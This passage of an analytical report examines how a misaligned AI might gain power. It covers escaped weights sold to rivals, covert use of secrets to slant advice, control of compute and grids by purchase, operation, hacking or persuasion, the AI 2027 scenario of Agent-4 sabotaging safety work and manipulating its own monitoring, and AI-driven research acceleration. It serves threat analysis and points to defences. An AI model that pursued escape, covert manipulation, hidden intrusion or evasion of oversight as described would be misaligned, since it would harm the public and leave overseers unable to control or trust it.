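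These discoveries show great ability, but OpenAI could not have patented the proofs themselves. American courts treat mathematical formulas as abstract ideas, which cannot be patented, and European law excludes mathematical methods as such. Some of the results also have no obvious use. One of the most celebrated is the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none", because the algorithms it makes fully reliable already have fast, working alternatives.

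To turn a useful discovery into a product, someone has to make it work outside the computer, show that it is safe, manufacture it and find buyers. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to look for drugs, took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease, and named that candidate in early 2021. In June 2025 it published the results of a trial with 71 patients, and it still had larger trials to run. If finding a molecule takes three of the twelve years needed to bring a drug to patients, an AI that could find it instantly would shorten the process by only a quarter.

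There is less evidence about inventions outside mathematics. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) states that agents already produce patentable work in drug discovery, chip design and materials research, but patentable work done with an agent's help is common and is weak evidence of what agents would invent alone. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. This is likely in fields where calculation causes the delay, but much less likely where researchers are waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover.

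Software is the main exception, because an AI can write, test and use it entirely on a computer. The most valuable software an AI has access to may be the AI itself. OpenAI, for example, published its proofs for free but did not release the model that produced them.

### What a model's own weights might be worth

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) consider what happens when such a model escapes. In their scenario, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. Alice then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha may begin with between 100 and a million times as many resources as the escaped copy. The copy avoids the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making an AI do what its owner wants, but it would need a very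 large advantage to catch up with Alpha by growth alone.

Xu and Shulman compare Alice to someone who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, 10,000 times less. They calculate that, even with twice the fund's yearly growth, the former employee would need 13 years to catch up. This is correct if "twice" refers to the growth *factor*, the number by which the money multiplies each year. The ratio of the fund's money to the employee's then halves every year, and 2 to the power of 13.3 is about 10,000. But if the fund grows by 5 per cent a year, the employee's money has to grow by 110 per cent a year.

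A reader called Hoagy took the comparison to mean twice the rate of *return*, such as 10 per cent against 5, and calculated 189 years. The exact figure is 198 years, because the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year rather than 1.05. The table shows results for other starting gaps.

| Starting gap | Twice the growth factor | Returns of 10% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 99 years |
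| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 198 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 years | 297 years |

However, the former employee's knowledge of the fund's secret trading strategies may be more valuable than the $100 million. It might be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund's wealth than 0.01 per cent, and the employee could sell it to another fund. Similarly, Alice consists of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the escaped copy has much of what Alpha spent its trillion dollars on. It could offer those weights to a competitor called Beta.

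Xu and Shulman estimate what Beta might pay. They assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth between one and three times the cost of training, that competition between Alpha and Beta would cut the available profits by half, and that Beta would get 10 to 50 per cent of the market. Applied one after another, the assumptions give these figures:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
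| Value of a monopoly | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Value once competition has halved profits | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Beta's share | $50 billion | $750 billion |

They give the same low figure but a high one of $1.5 trillion. To earn that much, Beta would have to capture half of the original $3 trillion and lose no profit to competition. The published range makes sense if competition cuts profits by at most half, with the full cut applied to the low estimate and no cut to the high one. If competition always cuts profits by half, the high estimate is $750 billion.

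The size of that cut is uncertain. Another reader, Ben Pace, objected that two competitors can keep undercutting each other until their prices reach the cost of production, and Xu replied that he had looked for data on this without success. In economic theory, the answer depends on how the companies compete. If two companies sell the same product and each can serve the whole market, neither makes a profit in the simplest model. If each instead chooses how much to produce, together they earn eight ninths of a monopolist's profit in the standard textbook case. Companies that rent out AI may be closer to the second case while chips are scarce, because neither has the capacity to take all of the other's customers. Beta's copy would then be worth up to about $1.3 trillion, but it might be worth very little if chips were plentiful.

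The estimate also assumes that Beta can use what it buys. Under American law, knowingly buying a stolen trade secret is a crime, and the owner can also sue. A court might have to decide whether a model can "steal" itself, but Beta could hardly argue that Alpha had agreed to the sale. Alpha would probably sue, since AI companies already bring such cases against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Xu and Shulman allow for this risk and suggest that Beta might be in another jurisdiction, perhaps one where export controls had kept it from buying Alpha's technology. A state, or a company with a state's protection, has the least to fear from a lawsuit, but it could also most easily take the weights and refuse to pay.

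Alice would have trouble getting paid by any buyer. Beta would want to test the model first, but once it had the weights it would no longer need Alice, and Alice couldn't sue for the money. Alice could withhold part of the weights until Beta paid, or offer to work for Beta without handing them over, though it would then have to find its own computers to run on. Beta would also expect Alice to sell copies to other companies, and each sale would lower the price the next buyer would pay. Alpha would probably also have a better model before long.

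Xu and Shulman mention distrust mainly as something that might put off Beta's customers, but Beta has more reason to distrust Alice than they do. It would be installing a system that had already escaped from one owner, and it would have to bear the alignment tax that Alice had avoided. Alice has reason to distrust Beta too. Whoever has the weights can retrain them, and a retrained copy might pursue Beta's goals with all of Alice's abilities. If Bostrom is right that most agents would want to keep their final goals unchanged, selling its weights is a dangerous way for an AI to raise money.

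Xu and Shulman conclude that a powerful AGI would carry intellectual property worth a small to moderate fraction of the world economy. Their argument assumes that investors see AGI coming. They quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if someone can raise enough money to train an AGI able to take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier and train a less powerful one. Investors would keep bidding up the price of chips and researchers until training such a system returned perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. A large share of the world's wealth would therefore have gone into the market for similar models by the time an AGI was powerful enough to be dangerous.

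The same assumption limits how much power one escaped model would have. If many investors have trained systems nearly as good as Alice, Beta would pay only for the difference between Alice and the best model it could get legally. Alice's weights would be worth most if Alpha were far ahead of everyone, which Christiano's argument makes unlikely. Even $750 billion is less than 1 per cent of the value of the world's listed companies.

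Some readers rejected the whole method. Donald Hobson argued against treating resources as a quantity that each side owns and slowly increases, because an AI might sabotage them, steal them or turn them against their owners. Daniel Kokotajlo compared Alice to the conquistadors Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated empires that had far more people and wealth than they did. He added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans.

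The comparison with the conquistadors shows that counting resources can be a very poor way to predict who wins. But Cortés and Pizarro had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had devastated the Aztec and Inca empires, so the conquistadors' own abilities explain only part of their success. Hobson's objection also applies to the estimate of Alice's value, because Alpha and its government could sabotage or seize what Alice had gained.

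Hoagy's other suggestion is that an AI with a small but visible advantage might grow without theft or war, through customers who chose to give it control of their assets. An investment company can grow much faster than its own profits would allow if people entrust it with their money, as they have entrusted more than $10 trillion to the American firm BlackRock.

### What a widely used system learns about people and companies

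Customers also entrust AI systems with information. Lawyers upload contracts, programmers paste in code, and managers ask for advice on unannounced plans. In 2023, after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT, Samsung banned its staff from using it and similar services. Nixon Peabody warns that using public AI tools can weaken a company's legal claim to its trade secrets and leaves records that an opponent in court can demand.

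A company with millions of such customers could in principle learn which firms are about to merge, which are short of cash and which products are failing. But the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't accumulate this information, and the copy that helps one law firm has no access to another copy's conversations with the opposing firm. The company that runs the service stores the conversations. Its employees can use them within the limits of contracts and privacy law, and may train the next model on some of them, though contracts with business customers often forbid it. Courts can obtain these records too. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence.

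The people who run a widely used system are therefore in a better position to exploit what it learns than the system is. In 2020, for example, the European Commission charged Amazon with using private data about independent sellers on its website to help its own retail business compete with them. Amazon promised to stop in 2022, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation, even though the company was easy to find and its managers had to answer questions.

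An AI that wanted to use such information for its own ends would have to get into the stored records or pass messages between copies of itself. The agents in the Hugging Face incident passed messages to each other even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, so separation is not completely reliable. An agent that works inside one company for months doesn't need to do either, because its employer may give it the whole firm's emails, accounts and plans. That access would give it detailed knowledge of one company instead of a little knowledge about thousands.

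Using a secret is often harder than learning it. An AI that knew about a coming merger could profit by buying shares before the announcement, but it would need a trading account, and regulators routinely examine trades made just before such news. The secret also becomes worthless once the companies announce the deal. A customer list or a manufacturing method stays valuable for longer, but a buyer would want to know where it came from.

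An AI that used secrets to shape its advice, without ever revealing them, would be much harder to notice. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $80 million for a business, a buyer would pay up to $120 million, and both ask the same system what to offer. If its copies could share what they had learned, the system could recommend any price in that range and so decide how the $40 million difference was divided. Each side would see only its own conversation, in which the advice looked reasonable.

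## How an AI could come to control infrastructure

An AI that had earned a fortune or learned valuable secrets would still depend on chips, buildings and electricity that belong to others. To make its position secure, it would need some control over compute, power grids, communications networks and, eventually, automated factories. It could buy these things, get the job of running them, break into the computers that operate them, or persuade the people in charge. The route it took would affect what kind of control it had and who could take that control away.

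| Route | What the AI gains | Who can reverse it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting | A legal claim, through a person or company acting as a front | The seller, regulators, courts, the front | As long as the bills are paid and nobody in authority objects |
| Running it for the owner | The ability to operate it, with consent | The owner | Until the owner wants to stop and still can |
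| Breaking in | The ability to operate it or deny it to others, without consent | Whoever runs the network, once they notice | From minutes to years |
| Persuasion | Whatever the persuaded person is able to do | That person, colleagues, managers | The belief may fade in months, but some acts are hard to undo |

### Buying and renting

Compute is the easiest infrastructure to get with money, because cloud companies rent it out by the hour. If a chip costs $3 an hour, a thousand of them cost about $26 million a year. The customer operates the chips, but the cloud company can switch them off. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some of its services, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit had been using them for surveillance for about three years. So a cloud company can quickly cut off even a government customer, but it may take years to discover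 that a customer is misusing its services.

Power companies, telephone networks and factories are harder to buy quietly. Regulators usually have to approve the sale of an electricity company, and many governments can undo a purchase that worries them. In November 2022 the British government ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in the country's largest chip factory, 16 months after Nexperia had taken full ownership.

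An AI would also need a person or company to act as its front, and that front might betray it. But buying infrastructure, unlike stealing it, would give the front the protection of the courts. A company that owned a power station, paid its staff and passed its inspections might keep the station for decades without anyone asking who made the company's decisions.

### Running it for the owner

An AI could gain control of a facility without buying or stealing it if the owner asks the AI to run it. The best-known account of how this might go wrong is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that does most of its research and also looks after its computer security. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't try to escape from its data centre because an escape might be noticed. If it stays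 and seems trustworthy, it will get more responsibility and the chance to design its successor.

In the story, an older AI finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and the safety team wants to stop using it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 offers to optimise power plants and data centres, develop profitable products and help the military, and the committee gives it more autonomy in all these areas. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 advises the most powerful people in the government. It considers a coup but decides against one because humans could probably still "pull the plug". In mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but officials almost always grant it.

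The people with the legal right to switch Agent-5 off keep that right throughout the story. Agent-5 stays in control because they depend on it, trust it and fear falling behind. It also manages what they see, since it helped design the system that monitors it.

The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it as something like the single most likely path, and the authors' median dates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. It also depends on a combination of hidden goals in a model, failed monitoring, a close race and a close vote. If two committee members had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using Agent-4, and the scenario has an alternative ending in which the company slows down.

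In practice, infrastructure operators have been more cautious. In 2016 Google began using an AI system that advised engineers on how to cool its data centres. In 2018 it let the system adjust the cooling directly, within limits set by the engineers, who could take back control at any time. Energy savings averaged about 30 per cent. Power grids have long relied on software that adjusts power stations every few seconds, but it follows fixed rules. When California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI in 2025, the tool was mainly meant to read outage reports and pick out what mattered to engineers.

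Owners have so far given AI wide authority mainly where mistakes do little harm, as in Mona's café, and narrow authority where a mistake could black out a city. But Google's system went from giving advice to taking action in two years, because it worked and saved money. A power-seeking AI would benefit from the same process, so it would have strong reason to do the job well.

An owner's ability to take back control can also weaken without anyone deciding to give it up. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the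 fall. Still, control-room staff who rarely run a grid themselves could plausibly lose skill in the same way, and keeping them in practice costs money that seems wasted while the AI works. If this happened in many institutions at once, people could lose influence without any single system taking over.

### Breaking in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network without human help. The network's designers had followed good security practice and, unlike in earlier tests, had not planted a way in.

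Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer.

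Progress over the year had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding three times out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery, in 3 of 10. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached that level.

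Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the conditions of the December test favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. A mistake in the set-up gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. The test is strong evidence that current models can get into a carefully built network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one with people on duty.

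That difference matters because an intruder who wants to use infrastructure, rather than steal something and leave, has to stay. Defenders can sometimes shut an intruder out within minutes. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which human specialists from the American cybersecurity agency CISA broke into two organisations at their request. At a water utility, defenders isolated the three affected computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At a government organisation, nobody acted on the alerts, which were buried among thousands of false alarms, and the attackers reached sensitive systems undetected.

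The water utility only partly stopped the testers. They continued with access that its staff had given them and reached a computer at the edge of the systems that run the physical plant before defenders cut them off again. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the testers eventually gained full control of systems at both organisations.

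People can also work around a computer they no longer trust. In July 2026 a cyberattack hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes how workers in the city of Braham noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower normally holds two days' supply. In Plymouth, officials disconnected the affected equipment and ran it by hand. Officials could not have done this at a plant with no workers and no manual controls, which supports Carlsmith's point that automated infrastructure is easier for an AI to control.

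An intruder who does nothing noticeable can remain undetected for much longer. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers seem to have been preparing for a possible conflict rather than using the access. An AI could do the same, but if it would lose the access by using it, the access is mainly useful as a threat. It won't provide a steady supply of computing power, because whoever pays for the electricity may notice the extra use.

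Controlling many sites undetected is also harder than controlling one. Suppose defenders have a 1 per cent chance each month of finding an intruder at any one site. An AI at one site has an 89 per cent chance of going undetected for a year. If it is at 100 sites, its chance of going undetected at all of them is 37 per cent in the first month and less than one in 100,000 over a year. Once defenders find it at one site, those at the other sites know what to look for. A very capable AI might push the monthly chance of detection far below 1 per cent, but the defenders could use AI too.

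### Persuading the people in charge

An AI that persuades an employee can gain any kind of control the employee has, from approving a contract to pulling out a cable. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

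| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

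The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate ones.

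AI also did better when money was involved. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. These effects faded. About ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

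People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find chances to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal assistant, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

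Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's views normally vary. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have made a difference of 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have made a difference of 21.

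This was partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the payment mentioned. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. The covert group also found the assistant slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

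An AI that helps run a power grid would have less trouble finding openings to persuade people. Its engineers would ask for its advice on the grid all day, and it could slant that advice without changing the subject. In this respect, the open conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues are the closer comparison, and they warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. However, neither study asked anyone to break a rule at work or risk a job, and giving 21 pence more to charity does not show that someone would be willing to hand over control of a substation.

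The fading of persuasion's effects would help protect an organisation from an AI that needs an engineer's support for years, but not from one that needs only a moment's cooperation, such as a signature or a password. The number of people who must agree matters at least as much. Suppose that employees decide independently. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of persuading each of 100 employees and needs only one of them, it succeeds 63 per cent of the time. If it needs three particular people and has a 20 per cent chance with each, it succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. Requiring several people to approve an important action is therefore a strong defence, unless those people all take advice from the same AI.

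### What the machines need from people

Whichever route an AI used, its infrastructure would keep breaking. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips for 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 220 of those interruptions. If each of these had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year and half of them in a little over seven years. Without maintenance, power and cooling equipment would probably fail well before then.

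Supplying electricity also takes people. A gas-fired power station needs a constant supply of fuel, and the diesel generators that back up a data centre typically hold enough for a day or two. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but somebody has to replace failed parts. Communications depend on undersea cables, which have roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, and ships with human crews repair them.

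Chips are probably the hardest thing to make without people. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Those machines contain parts from thousands of firms. An AI that seized a chip factory would soon need spare parts, pure chemicals and visiting engineers from companies it didn't control.

To do without people, an AI would need an economy of machines that could make all of its own essential parts. The machines would have to mine and refine materials, generate power, make chips, build robots and repair everything, including the repair machines. Researchers use the term "closure" for the share of its own needs that such a system can produce. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment and build a copy of itself in a year. The designers still expected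 to send some parts from Earth, such as computer chips.

A little algebra shows why the last few parts matter so much. Suppose that a machine economy uses goods worth *X* a year, makes a share *c* of them itself and imports the rest. Its imports are then worth (1 − *c*) × *X*, which means that

*X* = imports / (1 − *c*)

If a machine economy makes 90 per cent of what it uses (90 per cent closure), imports worth $1 billion support an economy of $10 billion. At 99 per cent closure, the same imports support $100 billion. Higher closure therefore lets a machine economy grow very large with little trade. But if the imported 1 per cent consists of chips, the suppliers can stop selling them, and the whole $100 billion economy will run down as its existing chips fail.

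*AI 2027* gives the most specific recent estimate of how quickly AI could build up an industrial base. In its scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans the work and governments waive most regulations. Human workers build the factories, with an AI called Agent-5 instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that such an economy would double in about a year without trading with the human economy, and faster with that trade.

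A million robots a month would be about 22 times the 2024 rate, when the International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots over the whole year. The increase is less extraordinary compared with the output of the car industry, which makes more than 7 million vehicles a month, and some car factories could presumably switch to robots. Fully automated production already exists on a small scale. The Japanese company Fanuc has a plant where robots build other robots, sometimes for weeks without supervision, though other firms supply many of the parts. In the scenario, people build the first factories, which avoids some of the delay, but construction still takes time however good the plans are.

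Until an AI could keep itself running with almost no human labour, it would put itself at risk by harming or frightening the people it depended on. Agent-5, an AI in the scenario "AI 2027", reasons in roughly this way when it decides not to attempt a coup. Human labour therefore gives people bargaining power, but only if they know whom they are working for. A technician who replaces a faulty chip as part of a normal job may have no way of knowing which model the chip will run or what that model is trying to do.

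### Who owns the data centres

A few companies own or lease most of the world's largest AI data centres. By October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. CFG, a European think tank, warns that power may concentrate among those who control AI supply chains, including model developers and chip suppliers.

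Such concentration makes it harder for an AI to acquire a lot of compute in secret. Few sellers could supply it, and a big data centre is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a city. If an AI misbehaved, governments would need to contact only a handful of companies. In *AI 2027*, officials and OpenBrain agree on a system for emergency shutdowns of data centres where anyone detects something suspicious.

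But concentration also makes a single failure more damaging. Suppose that five companies have equal shares of the world's compute and that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of gaining control at each. On average it gets 10 per cent of the compute, the same as if one company owned everything. But its chance of getting more than half is 10 per cent with one owner and less than 1 per cent with five. This assumes that the five chances are independent. If all five companies use the same model to run their data centres, a hidden flaw in that model could affect them all at once, and having five owners would help much less.

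An AI that already worked for one of these companies might gain from concentration without seizing anything. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's compute, and the White House makes plans to raise this to 50 per cent by using an existing law to take over the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors. The plan is meant to keep the US ahead of China, but it would also more than double the compute available to whatever system ran OpenBrain's operations.

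Policing therefore works best against an AI that comes from outside, because the owners want to keep it out. They have much less reason to act against a system they chose and that makes them money. Switching it off could also harm other people. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and government websites in several countries for much of a day. Shutting down a suspect system on a similar scale would certainly cause damage, and officials might have to decide whether to do it while the evidence against the AI was still open to doubt.

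## How quickly an early advantage could grow

Officials deciding whether to shut down a suspect system would want to know how much time they had, which depends on how fast its holdings were growing. An AI that starts with very little has to outgrow whoever already holds the resources. Suppose a rival has *G* times as much as the AI, the AI's holdings multiply by *a* each year, and the rival's multiply by *b*. The gap shrinks by a factor of *a*/*b* each year, so the AI draws level after *t* years, where

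*t* = log *G* / log(*a* / *b*)

The 13 years that the former hedge-fund employee needed came from this formula. It is easier to use with relative doublings, each of which doubles the AI's holdings compared with its rival's. A million is about 2 to the power of 20, so an AI with a millionth of its rival's resources needs about 20 relative doublings to catch up. That takes 20 years at one doubling a year, 5 years at one a quarter, and less than a week at the Omega team's rate of one every eight hours. The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles every year. At that rate, growing from a millionth of the world's industry to all of it would take 20 years, even if no one else's industry grew. The robot economy avoids this delay in the scenario because government help lets it start out large.

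The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. An AI that began with a millionth of its rival's resources would need about 20 doublings to catch up, and one that began with a billionth would need only about ten more. The growth would also look unimpressive until late, since the AI that began with a millionth would still have only about a thousandth of its rival's resources after ten doublings.

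### Whether the growth rate lasts

The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant, which is doubtful over a millionfold increase. The table shows how long 20 relative doublings take if the first takes three months and each later one takes a little more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for all 20 |
|---|---|
| 20% longer | 47 years |
| 10% longer | 14 years |
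| The same | 5 years |
| 10% shorter | 2.2 years |
| 20% shorter | 1.2 years |

All five cases look almost the same for the first six months, so a short record of fast growth is weak evidence of which one applies.

Most ways an AI might make money belong in the upper rows. A trader's orders move prices more as they get larger, and a shop runs out of nearby customers. AI companies have so far been an exception. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. A company growing at Anthropic's rate would catch up with a rival ten times its size growing at OpenAI's rate in about two to two and a half years.

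Part of this acceleration comes from adding the two companies together. Even if each grew at a constant rate, the total's growth rate would rise as the faster-growing one made up more of it. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep to its trend once it earns most of the revenue. It can't for long, because a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that grew tenfold each year would have $50 trillion after three years, more than 40 per cent of what the world now produces.

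### AI that improves AI

The main reason to expect the lower rows of the table is that AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do all of that research, from choosing the questions to training the next model. "Software" here means the algorithms and training methods, not the chips. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software further. But easier discoveries tend to come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

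Which effect wins depends on a number called *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But it also starts with twice as many AI researchers at work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 1, doublings come at a steady pace. If it is above 1, each gain in research ability more than offsets the added difficulty of the next, so progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

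Small differences in *r* have large effects. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and with *r* at 0.8 it takes about 19 per cent more. If the first doubling takes three months, 20 doublings take about 2 years at the higher value and 41 years at the lower. Nobody can measure *r* precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated it at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

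The formula would let progress accelerate forever, which is impossible because there must be some limit to how much a given chip can do. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the process with such a limit. They also account for the fact that a thousand researchers working in parallel don't get a thousand times as much done as one. Letting *r* vary from 0.4 to 3.6, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on the ranges they chose, but the progress they predict is much faster than business as usual and much slower than a takeover in a weekend.

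Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add two further feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they describe as a rough note. AI could design better chips, and it could help produce more of them. Both loops involve factories and equipment, so they would probably start later and run more slowly. The software loop matters most to the claim that an AI could pull ahead quickly because it needs no new hardware.

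### The compute bottleneck

AI research depends on experiments that use a lot of compute. If a company gains a million AI systems that do research but no more chips, most of those systems might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however clever its designers are.

A small change to the model shows how much this could slow progress. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, doubling the labour alone multiplies the output by only the square root of 2. With *r* still at 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 26 per cent longer than the last, rather than 11 per cent less time. Progress therefore slows instead of accelerating, although discoveries are no harder to make than in the original model.

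Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If better software halves the number of chips an experiment needs, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, experiments are no longer a bottleneck and the original condition applies again.

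The disagreement is largely about which experiments matter. Many ideas can be tried on small models, and those trials get cheaper. But some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and a company can find this out only by testing them at close to full size. Companies tend to spend whatever compute they have on their largest models, so the number of full-size tests they can run may hardly rise. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because the best evidence is in the companies' records of which ideas still worked at larger scale.

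Thomas Kwa of METR makes a related point about programming, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant programming would only double the researcher's output. Figures for how much more code a company's staff write can therefore greatly overstate how much its research has sped up.

### What happened in 2026

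The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

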